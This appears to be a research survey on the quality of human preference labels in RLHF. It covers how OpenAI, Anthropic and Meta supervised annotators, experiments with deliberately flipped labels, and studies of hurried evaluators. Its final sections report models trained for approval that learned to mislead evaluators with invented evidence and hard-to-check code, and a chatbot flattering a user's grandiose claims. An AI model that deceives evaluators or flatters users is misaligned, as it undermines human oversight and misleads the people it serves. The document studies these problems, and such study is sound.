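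Stiennon and colleagues treated researchers' labels as a "gold standard", but they write that this is probably not appropriate for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they say developers should hire people from the groups that the technology affects. OpenAI adds that the method can train a model toward a well-defined goal but can't determine what that goal should be.

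OpenAI's trained annotators were a narrow group. In a voluntary survey of 21 of them, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, about 85% had a university degree, and none was over 60. That may be good enough for judging summaries of Reddit posts. But if they had been labeling answers about religion or politics, testing them for agreement with researchers would have removed annotators for holding different views, and each removal would have raised the agreement rate.

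## How later training programs spent their annotation hours

After its 2020 summarization experiment, OpenAI supervised annotators closely in its next two large labeling projects, one on novels and one on general instructions. Anthropic chose lighter supervision for the assistant it described in 2022, and Meta collected over a million comparisons for the chatbot it released in 2023. These programs are several years old, but all four teams explained how they used their annotators and what they thought they gained.

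### Choosing and supervising annotators

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize novels. An annotator needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, so the researchers cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Annotators judged each summary only against the text the model had worked from, which took less than a fiftieth of the time.

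Many of these annotators had worked on the 2020 experiment. OpenAI again trained them and paid them by the hour. A second annotator often wrote detailed feedback on a finished task, and the annotator who had done it could reply. The crowdsourcing studies give some reason to doubt that these exchanges improve people's later work, but they tested brief discussions rather than months of feedback.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices on the first two tasks and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written responses, though they made the final selection subjectively. They trained those they chose and answered questions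 in a shared chat room. They kept the team small because close contact is easier with a few people who work full time.

Anthropic spent much less effort on checking labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They read samples of workers' writing instead of checking their labels because it was easier. They started with experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, looked at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. Later they added people from Upwork after a similarly light check.

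The researchers didn't remove anyone for disagreeing with others. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking. Twenty people is a small group, though, and a bad habit shared by several of them would affect a large share of the labels.

In Meta's program, described in *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected these labels in weekly batches so that each batch covered the latest model's answers. It also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so it still had to check the data vendors supplied.

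The table sets the programs side by side. Its agreement figures come from different tasks and measure different things.

| Program | Annotators | Supervision | Labels per comparison | Dataset | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, books | Many from the 2020 team | Training, hourly pay, feedback from a second annotator | Apparently one | About 100,000 comparisons and written summaries | Nearly 80% between annotators, on summaries of whole books |
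| OpenAI, InstructGPT | About 40 | Screening test, training, chat room | Mostly one, to save money | 33,207 prompts with 4–9 ranked answers each | 72.6% between training annotators, 77.3% between held-out ones |
| Anthropic | About 20 produced 80% of the early data | Spot checks of writing | One | About 162,000 comparisons | About 63% between researchers and annotators |
| Meta | Hired through vendors | Written guidelines, weekly batches | Apparently one | 1,418,091 comparisons | 0.37–0.55 on a chance-corrected scale, in evaluations of helpfulness |

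All four teams seem to have preferred new comparisons to repeated labels, regardless of their views on supervision. Ouyang and colleagues did see a drawback in this, because labeling some examples several times would have shown them where their annotators disagreed, and so where a single model was unlikely to please everyone.

### When annotators follow instructions

Close supervision makes annotators apply the researchers' standards, including the bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers suspect their instruction caused such hedging. If so, a screening test would not have helped, because annotators who followed the instruction would have agreed with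 the researchers.

The same team told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers say the evaluation priorities reflect what they really cared about. They put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model when to refuse a request involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later. More careful training labels would have taught the reward model these helpfulness-first priorities more accurately.

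A good instruction can also remove a habit that annotators share. The 2020 annotators had tended to prefer long summaries. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to treat each summary's length as a budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. They report that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. Following this instruction probably took annotators little extra time.

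Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. Annotators often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, a systematic error they could have avoided by taking a few seconds to test each link.

The reward model had a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues tested it on comparisons written by people, and it chose the intended answer 86% of the time. In its three most confident mistakes, it scored a sophisticated but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst was on a question about how American presidential elections work. The model scored a detailed explanation far above an apology for not knowing, although the explanation said a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes and the real number is 270.

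Careless labels may not be the only reason, since the reward model had trained only on answers written by models. An annotator could also reasonably find a mostly correct explanation more helpful than an apology. But an annotator who doesn't check facts can't tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

For its safety data, Meta asked annotators whether each answer was safe, as well as which one they preferred. It left out every comparison in which someone had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer answer. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes the cases that might have shown that belief to be wrong.

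### What each team gained

The 2020 researchers did not test whether their annotators' hours would have been better spent writing summaries for the model to imitate. Wu and colleagues tested this on passages from books, with the same annotators writing summaries and comparing the model's.

Annotators needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. A written summary therefore took about 6.5 minutes including the reading. The researchers usually collected three comparisons for each reading, so the measured time fell to 1.8 minutes per comparison. The table uses these rates to convert the experiment's label counts to hours.

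| Training data | Approximate hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | 1,080 | |
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | 690 | About as good as 10,000 written summaries |
| 20,000 written summaries | 2,170 | |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 | Significantly better than 20,000 written summaries |

After the model had learned from several thousand written examples, collecting comparisons was a better use of annotators' hours than collecting more examples. This supports spending hours on preference labels, but it doesn't show whether those labels needed close supervision, because trained annotators produced all the data. Even so, the best model's book summaries were much worse on average than those written by people, and just over 5% of them scored 6 out of 7.

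Ouyang and colleagues reported a larger gain. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks at the time, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building larger models. Again, they had no loosely supervised team of annotators for comparison.

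The researchers tested whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people. But the new people had presumably passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the experiment could not detect habits that the whole team shared.

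Anthropic's results show that more data can partly make up for noisy labels. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators did. The model was trained on the annotators' labels, but the random errors in them had apparently canceled out. Each doubling of the training data also improved its accuracy by roughly the same amount.

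Bai and colleagues also looked for overoptimization by splitting their data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with the other as well. The two sets of scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. This is a good test for errors that depend on how the labels were split, but it cannot catch a preference for broken links, because the same annotators labeled both halves and both reward models could have learned it.

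*Llama 2* provides the most evidence about volume. It reports that reward models of every size were still improving when Meta had used all its data, and suggests that more annotation would help. But Meta measured accuracy against labels from its own annotators. If those annotators had shared a mistake, measured accuracy would have kept rising as the reward models learned it.

The paper goes too far when it says that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better policy. In Meta's own evaluations, the size of the gain depended on the judge. Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT was larger when judged by Meta's reward models than by GPT-4, although GPT-4 still preferred Llama 2-Chat more than 60% of the time. In a separate test with human judges, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

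If each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons took two minutes, the work would have taken about 47,000 hours, equivalent to more than 20 people working full time for a year. Two minutes may well be too low, since annotators also wrote the prompts and the average conversation had about four turns.

Meta made the opposite choice for written answers. It set aside millions of examples from outside sources and found that several thousand carefully written ones gave notably better results. It stopped collecting them at 27,540. When the researchers examined 180 examples, the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', so they shifted more annotation effort to comparisons. They argue that a model trained to imitate people can't write much better than the best of them and also picks up the worst writing. People can still choose the better of two answers they couldn't have written. A developer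 can therefore want a small, careful set of written examples and a very large set of comparisons in the same project.

### Why agreement rates cannot rank the programs

Comparing the two datasets by the effective-number formula means treating every disagreement with researchers as an error and assuming that the two tasks were equally hard. On those assumptions, a label that matches researchers 63% of the time, as Anthropic's did, is worth about a third of one that matches them 73% of the time, the estimate for OpenAI's 2020 training data. Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons would be worth about 52,000 of OpenAI's. But OpenAI's annotators judged short summaries by a detailed set of rules, while Anthropic's judged answers in open-ended conversations by their own idea of helpfulness. Some of their disagreement with researchers was therefore a difference of interpretation that Anthropic had allowed.

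As in the 2020 experiment, the choice of answer pairs matters just as much. Meta reports how often its reward models predicted annotators' choices at each strength of preference:

| Annotator's choice was | Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | Safety model, safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

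*Llama 2* reports that annotators also agreed more often when the two answers were more distinct. Agreement can therefore fall as a model improves, because more of its answers are good and annotators have to choose between nearly equal ones. Teams also differ in how they treat close calls. Anthropic, for example, left comparisons out of its dataset if the annotator had expressed the weakest available preference.

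Preparation makes a difference too. The annotators who agreed nearly 80% of the time about book summaries had each read the whole book, and few developers could spend that much time on ordinary labels. On the intermediate summaries, Wu and colleagues found that agreement fell when annotators worked from less coherent text. They suggest they may have moved to the higher levels of summary too early, when the model's own confusing summaries made good labels hard to give. If so, improving the model first might have raised label quality more than training the annotators further.

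Meta reported annotator agreement as Gwet's AC2 instead of a percentage. This statistic adjusts for chance agreement and gives partial credit when two ratings are close. On helpfulness, the score was lowest when the two models were about equally good. On safety, it averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's answers and was lower for models that broke the safety rules more often. When nearly every answer is safe, annotators can agree by calling everything safe, so part of that high score reflects the model's behavior.

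Comparing agreement rates can be misleading even within one company. InstructGPT's unscreened annotators agreed with one another more often than its screened annotators did, but the unscreened group may have judged easier pairs. Ranking the programs would require giving all the annotators the same pairs and comparing their choices with an outside standard, which nobody appears to have done.

### Specialists and AI judges

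As models take on more specialized work, developers need people who can tell whether an answer is right. The 2026 JudgmentBench study, for example, used practicing lawyers, at roughly $4 to $32 a comparison. At those prices, Anthropic's approach of collecting many labels with little checking is much less attractive. Misunderstood instructions would waste much more money, and an hour spent explaining them to a specialist costs only as much as about 31 of that specialist's labels.

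Language models are now an alternative to human annotators for less specialized work. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's ability to make their own decisions, used OpenAI's o3 model as one of its judges. To check these judgments, the researchers had 468 Prolific workers score 900 answers, with about five workers per answer. A typical worker's agreement with the average score of the others, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32, while o3's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

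This comparison slightly favors o3, because its scores were compared with an average that included one more person and was therefore a little less noisy. That is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers also read some of the answers where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They thought the workers might have lacked knowledge or spent too little time on each answer, even though the study included attention checks and asked them to explain the problems they found.

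An AI judge may therefore be the better choice for a developer who would otherwise buy one quick label from a crowdworker. But a judge will also agree more closely with most workers if it favors the same confident false claims they do, so the developer will still need someone to check the facts.

A program can check some answers without either kind of annotator, by running code against a set of tests or comparing the result of a calculation with a known solution. Legal memos and advice to worried patients can't be checked this way, so a specialist's time is most useful on answers like these.

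## Reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels

The large training programs changed many things at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of label quality. Researchers can isolate the effect of random labeling errors, one part of label quality, by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of an existing dataset's comparisons and training a reward model on the result. Some also replace the annotators with a gold reward model, whose scores they treat as the truth, so they know which labels are wrong.

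### What flips do to the scores

Flipping labels at random at rate *e* multiplies the gap between an answer's win rate and 50% by 1 − 2*e*. As long as *e* is below 50%, the better answer still wins most of its recorded comparisons and gets the higher score, but the predicted probability that it wins moves toward 50%.

The scores also move closer together. With 30% of labels flipped, an answer that leads by 2 points wins 65% of the recorded labels instead of 88%, and the best-fitting gap is 0.63. No fitted gap can exceed 0.85, because even an answer that everyone prefers wins only 70% of the recorded labels. True gaps of 3 and 5 shrink to 0.76 and 0.83, so the reward model's scores barely separate a clearly better answer from an overwhelmingly better one.

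All this assumes that the reward model averages over many similar comparisons instead of memorizing individual labels. When a comparison has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows in the direction of that label, even if the label is wrong.

### How much accuracy survives

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons; UltraFeedback, which an AI model labeled; LMSYS, which contains people's votes between chatbots; and SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the training labels flipped.

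| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is "unaffected" until 30–40% of labels are flipped. Their table contradicts this, since every reward model lost at least 4.6% of its accuracy and one lost 21.1%. These percentages also understate the losses, because a reward model that has learned nothing still gets half of the comparisons right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, falling to random guessing would lose only 29% of it.

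A fairer measure is how much of the model's lead over random guessing remains after labels are flipped. This depends on the model's peak accuracy, so the next table shows the measure for the worst and best results at several possible peaks.

| Peak accuracy | Lead over guessing kept, worst result (78.9%) | Lead over guessing kept, best result (95.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9% | 80% |
| 70% | 26% | 84% |
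| 80% | 44% | 88% |
| 100% | 58% | 91% |

InstructGPT's reward models predicted annotators' choices about 72% of the time, so a peak accuracy of around 70% is plausible for human labels. With that peak, the best result is still good, but the worst reward model has lost about three quarters of its accuracy above chance. Even with a peak of 100%, it would have lost 42%.

Under the effective-number formula, a 30% flip rate leaves each label worth 16% of its former value, whatever mistakes the dataset already contained, so it should reduce accuracy roughly as much as discarding 84% of the data. Shen and colleagues found that some datasets, including HH-RLHF, need only 10–25% of their examples to reach 95% of their full-data accuracy. The formula therefore predicts a loss of around 5% on HH-RLHF, but the measured losses were between 7% and 21%.

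The two worst results in the table come from the plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which may have memorized flipped labels. They may also just be due to bad training runs, since the table gives one figure for each combination and no margin of error. The chat version did much better on HH-RLHF, but Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

On RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models, the chat and safety scores did not change significantly until 40% of labels were flipped. Most of the models were too weak on the harder chat and reasoning tests to show a difference.

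The researchers suggest that better datasets tolerate more noise and that new datasets should come with a measure of this tolerance. But tolerance would be a misleading measure of quality, because a dataset of purely random labels would get a perfect score. A reward model trained on it would have 50% accuracy, and flipping 30% of the labels would leave that accuracy unchanged.

Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved toward one half as the flip rate rose. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For one UltraFeedback model, calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped. The original model had been overconfident, and the flipped labels made it less confident. The lower error doesn't make it a better reward model, since, as the researchers point out, a model that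 gave every comparison a probability of one half could have no calibration error.

### Many noisy labels or fewer clean ones

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) varied both the quality and the number of labels in over 12,000 training runs. The labels came from gold reward models, with deliberate mistakes added. If the gold scores of two answers differ by Δ, the simulated annotator chooses the better one with probability σ(βΔ), where β represents the annotator's skill. Mistakes are therefore most common when the two answers are about equally good, which is more realistic than flipping every label with the same probability.

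The researchers tested error rates from 5% to 38% with 40,000 labels. They also varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed level of skill. They judged each reward model by best-of-500 sampling, in which a language model writes 500 answers to a prompt, the reward model selects the one it rates highest, and the gold model scores that answer. Scores fell as the error rate rose.

How much performance fell depended on the training method. The researchers compared the Bradley–Terry model with a simple classifier, which looks at each answer by itself and predicts whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifier did better at higher error rates. Human preference labels are probably wrong more than 10% of the time, so a developer may get more from a noisy dataset just by changing the training method. The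 peer-reviewed version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), also measured how often the chosen answer was better than the median one, and the classifiers generally did better on that measure too.

An appendix combines the two experiments by testing every error rate with every dataset size. A developer could use such a grid to find how many noisy labels match a smaller, cleaner set. By the effective-number formula, 40,000 labels with a 38% error rate are worth about 2,300 error-free ones, while 5,000 labels with a 5% error rate are worth about 4,050. The smallest of the cleaner sets should therefore beat a noisy one eight times its size. However, the formula assumes that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. In this experiment the mistakes fell mostly on close pairs, where they do less harm, so the noisy labels were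 probably worth more than 2,300 error-free ones. Sun and colleagues used the grid to compare training methods and did not calculate how many noisy labels match a cleaner set.

Sun and colleagues use their model of annotator mistakes to calculate that if the quality of answers follows a bell curve, annotators at one level of skill will label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling either their skill or the spread in quality between the answers raises this to 77.8%. A developer who can't afford to train annotators might therefore get more accurate labels by generating more varied answers.

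Comparing answers to different prompts increased the spread and produced better reward models, especially when the answers to a single prompt were all about equally good. But a gold model can score any answer to any prompt, whereas a person would have to decide whether a decent recipe is better than a decent poem. Many people would find that question meaningless, and they would have to read two prompts per comparison instead of one.

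### From the labels to the policy

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) directly measured the quality of the policy's answers, which is what a developer ultimately cares about. They trained a small language model on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts using direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. They used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to supply the labels and later to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting point.

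When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the policy beat its starting point more than half the time, but with completely random labels it became worse than its starting point.

The effective-number formula helps explain why the damage accelerates. Reward models tend to gain a similar amount each time the dataset doubles, so the damage depends on how many times the errors have halved the effective number of labels.

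| Flip rate | Error-free labels that 10,000 labels are worth | Times the dataset has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 3,600 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1,600 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 400 | 4.6 |
| 45% | 100 | 6.6 |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% does less harm than halving the number of labels, while raising it from 30% to 40% does as much harm as halving the number twice. Gao and colleagues report that 20–40% of the labels in datasets that developers use are wrong. Additional errors become much more harmful within that range, so lowering the error rate by a few percentage points could help a team near the top of it a lot and a team near the bottom much less. The reported range probably includes some differences of taste counted as errors, though.

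### Why accuracy can hold while the policy suffers

A reward model's accuracy can fall only slightly while the policy gets much worse. Accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of answers, but training pushes the policy toward the answers with the highest scores, and unusually high scores are often mistakes. Suppose that the true quality of answers and the reward model's errors both follow bell curves. If accuracy drops from 75% to 70%, a relative fall of 7%, the improvement from picking the highest-scoring answer falls by 17%.

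Flipped labels can do more damage when a feature of answers is rare, because flips cancel out only where there are enough labels. Suppose an odd phrase makes answers worse, but only five comparisons in the dataset depend on it. With a 30% flip rate, there is a 16% chance that most of those five labels are wrong, and the reward model may then learn to reward the phrase. A large dataset contains many such rare features, so the reward model will probably get some of them wrong.

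An accuracy test would barely detect a rare flaw to which the reward model gives its highest scores. If one answer in 1,000 has such a flaw, only about 0.2% of pairs contain a flawed answer, so accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points at most. But 500 answers to the same prompt have a 39% chance of including at least one flawed answer, and best-of-500 sampling will then choose it.

Flips can also weaken the training signal without changing the order of any answers. If the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point has a weight of 1 and the better answer scores 2 points higher, the ideal policy multiplies that answer's odds by e², or about 7.4. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the gap to 0.63 and the multiplier to 1.9. The developer can fix this by lowering the penalty, but that also gives the policy more freedom to find answers that the reward model overrates.

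Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied overoptimization with 25% of labels flipped. They trained small reward models on 46,000 prompts, optimized a policy's answers against them, and judged the results with a larger gold model. In best-of-*n* sampling, the reward model chose from up to 12,500 answers.

As a remedy, they trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They tried three ways of combining the scores: using the average, using the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores differed. With best-of-*n* sampling, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging alone still led to overoptimization, but the other two methods did not.

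Reinforcement learning gave similar results. With noisy labels and a single reward model, the researchers needed a drift penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which clearly made the policy worse. With a cautious ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably hurt the policy.

The five reward models disagreed much more when labels were noisy, which helped the cautious methods detect doubtful answers. However, all five were trained on the same flipped labels. If most of the labels on some feature are wrong, all five may learn the same mistake and agree, so an ensemble can't protect a developer from a preference that annotators share. Coste and colleagues report accuracies of 60–75% for all their reward models together, without separating clean from noisy labels, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the flips reduced accuracy.

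### Removing, reversing or discounting doubtful labels

Developers can also try to repair the labels. Gao and colleagues did this by removing the pairs in which they had least confidence. This did not help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often. When mistakes were concentrated on close pairs, keeping only pairs with at least 80% confidence improved the policy at every error rate, even though it removed over half the data. A threshold of 99% removed too much data and made the policy worse.

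In OpenAI's 2020 experiment, by contrast, dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate. The difference may come from how each team measured confidence. OpenAI used what annotators reported, while Gao and colleagues calculated it from the gold model's scores. No developer has those scores, so Gao and colleagues' result is best read as an upper limit on what filtering can achieve.

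Reversing doubtful labels can work better than removing them, but only if most of them are wrong. Suppose 8,000 labels have a 20% error rate and a developer suspects another 2,000. By the effective-number formula, the developer should keep the suspect labels if fewer than about 36% of them are wrong, reverse them if more than about 64% are wrong, and drop them if the share is in between. If labels are flipped uniformly at random at a rate below 50%, no group is worth reversing unless the developer has another way to spot the mistakes.

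A gentler option is to leave the labels alone and change the loss. If the flip rate is *e* and the recorded winner leads by *d* points, the probability of the recorded label is (1−*e*)σ(*d*) + *e*σ(−*d*), so the developer can train with

$$\text{loss} = -\log\left[(1-e)\,\sigma(d) + e\,\sigma(-d)\right]$$

Including the flip rate, *e*, in the loss lets the reward model treat a surprising label as a probable flip. Under the ordinary loss, a label that contradicts a five-point lead produces a gradient of 0.99 on the score gap, close to the maximum of 1. With *e* set to 30%, the gradient is about 0.01. With enough data and the correct flip rate, the gaps between scores widen back to their true size.

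In label smoothing, a simpler change, the developer trains the reward model to give each recorded winner a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. This limits how far the scores can move to fit one label, which discourages memorization. But it pulls probabilities toward one half, just as flips do, so it can't restore the score gaps that flips have shrunk.

Gao and colleagues tested two other safeguards against memorization. A stronger drift penalty generally didn't help. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't help either, and higher rates clearly made the policy worse.

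Reversing labels and discounting surprising ones carry the same risk as targeted relabeling. If the reward model has learned to favor long answers, the developer may overrule annotators who rightly chose a short one.

### Mistakes that depend on the answers

Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate, and they concluded that the rate matters more than the type. The first kind gave every label the same chance of being flipped, and the second flipped mostly labels on close pairs. The third added a random error to each answer's score before comparing them, to imitate an imperfect reward model. But they drew that error separately for each answer, whereas a real reward model that overrates lists will overrate them every time. None of the three kinds favored any particular feature of an answer, so the conclusion holds only for mistakes that don't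 favor one.

Two datasets with the same error rate can affect a reward model very differently. Suppose that the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs. If a computer flips 20% of the labels at random, the labels favor the longer answer in only 56% of pairs, which understates the advantage of length. Now suppose that annotators make mistakes only when the longer answer is worse, and choose it in half of those cases. Again 20% of the labels are wrong, but they now favor the longer answer in 80% of pairs. If the reward model could use only length, its score gap in favor of the longer answer would be 0.24 in the first case and 1.39 in the second, compared with a true gap of 0.41.

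None of these experiments flipped labels in the second way, although doing so would take only one extra line of code. They suggest that reward models can tolerate a fair number of random errors, especially when fewer than 30% of labels are flipped. To justify quick labeling with these results, a developer would also have to show that hurried annotators make mostly random mistakes.

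## What evaluators miss when time is short

Hurried annotators seem to make many of the same mistakes as one another, especially believing answers that sound confident. The best evidence comes from two studies that compared quick human judgments with a more reliable standard, although neither varied how much time people had.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people overlook errors in confidently worded text. They asked several language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious. Workers recruited through Prolific marked each response for seven kinds of error, and the authors carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves.

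The table shows how often each group found an error. It leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone | Factual errors: workers, authors | Misstates the request: workers, authors | Repetition: workers, authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1%, 12.5% | 8.5%, 14.6% | 2.3%, 4.2% |
| No instruction | 4.3%, 20.3% | 5.0%, 15.2% | 3.2%, 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2%, 24.6% | 2.6%, 19.3% | 1.2%, 10.5% |

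The workers reported a little over half as many factual errors as the authors when the wording was cautious, and about a tenth as many when it was assertive. The percentages imply that the authors checked only 50 to 60 responses in each tone, so the rise in their own figure from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. They also knew what they were testing and concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But if they had only been stricter than the workers, the gap should have been about the same for every tone.

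The workers earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a request and two responses and answer 14 questions about errors. Their instructions were to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but few of them can have done so thoroughly.

Ignorance probably doesn't explain all the missed errors. The workers also missed repetition and mismatches between a summary and the article in the request, especially in assertive responses, though spotting these takes no outside knowledge. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and let it influence their other judgments. To test this, they showed workers some responses paired with the wrong request. The workers rightly called these irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though the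 pairing doesn't change a response's factual accuracy.

A separate group rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did, and the ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). A reward model trained on such judgments could easily learn to favor a confident tone. Llama 2's chat model sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating, but the models differed in too many ways to attribute this to preference training.

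Trusting a confident answer is reasonable if confidence usually goes with accuracy. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants used an assistant whose wording matched its accuracy, and after about 20 rounds they relied on its confident answers 99% of the time. They averaged 97% accuracy. When the confident answers were wrong, participants still relied on them 73% of the time.

People also reward answers that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that matching the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. It also argues that correcting a reward model for one such preference can push the policy toward exploiting another. Lambert gives an example of flattery from a released product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an April 2025 update, it told a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

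### Three minutes for a long story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained for human approval. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model read a passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

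The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. Most people would need around 15 minutes to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words. To judge the programs, the researchers hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments. The researchers had dismissed people who did badly in a practice round, so these evaluators were probably better than an ordinary crowd.

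For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model trained on public votes between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often.

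| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Random slips can't explain the 58.5% error rate, because evaluators who guessed would have been wrong only half the time. If about half of the policy's answers were right, evaluators accepted wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than right ones.

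After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its "statement and statistics", which the model had made up. The wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluators' first test.

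Evaluators kept up their effort after the policy was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

### Why a larger majority makes it worse

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A single annotator will be wrong 60% of the time, but a majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to the shares of wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted on the reading task with the specialized reward model.

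| Chance that one person accepts the wrong answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% (before training) | 37% | 27% | 3% |
| 60% (example) | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 65% (after training) | 72% | 85% | 99.9% |

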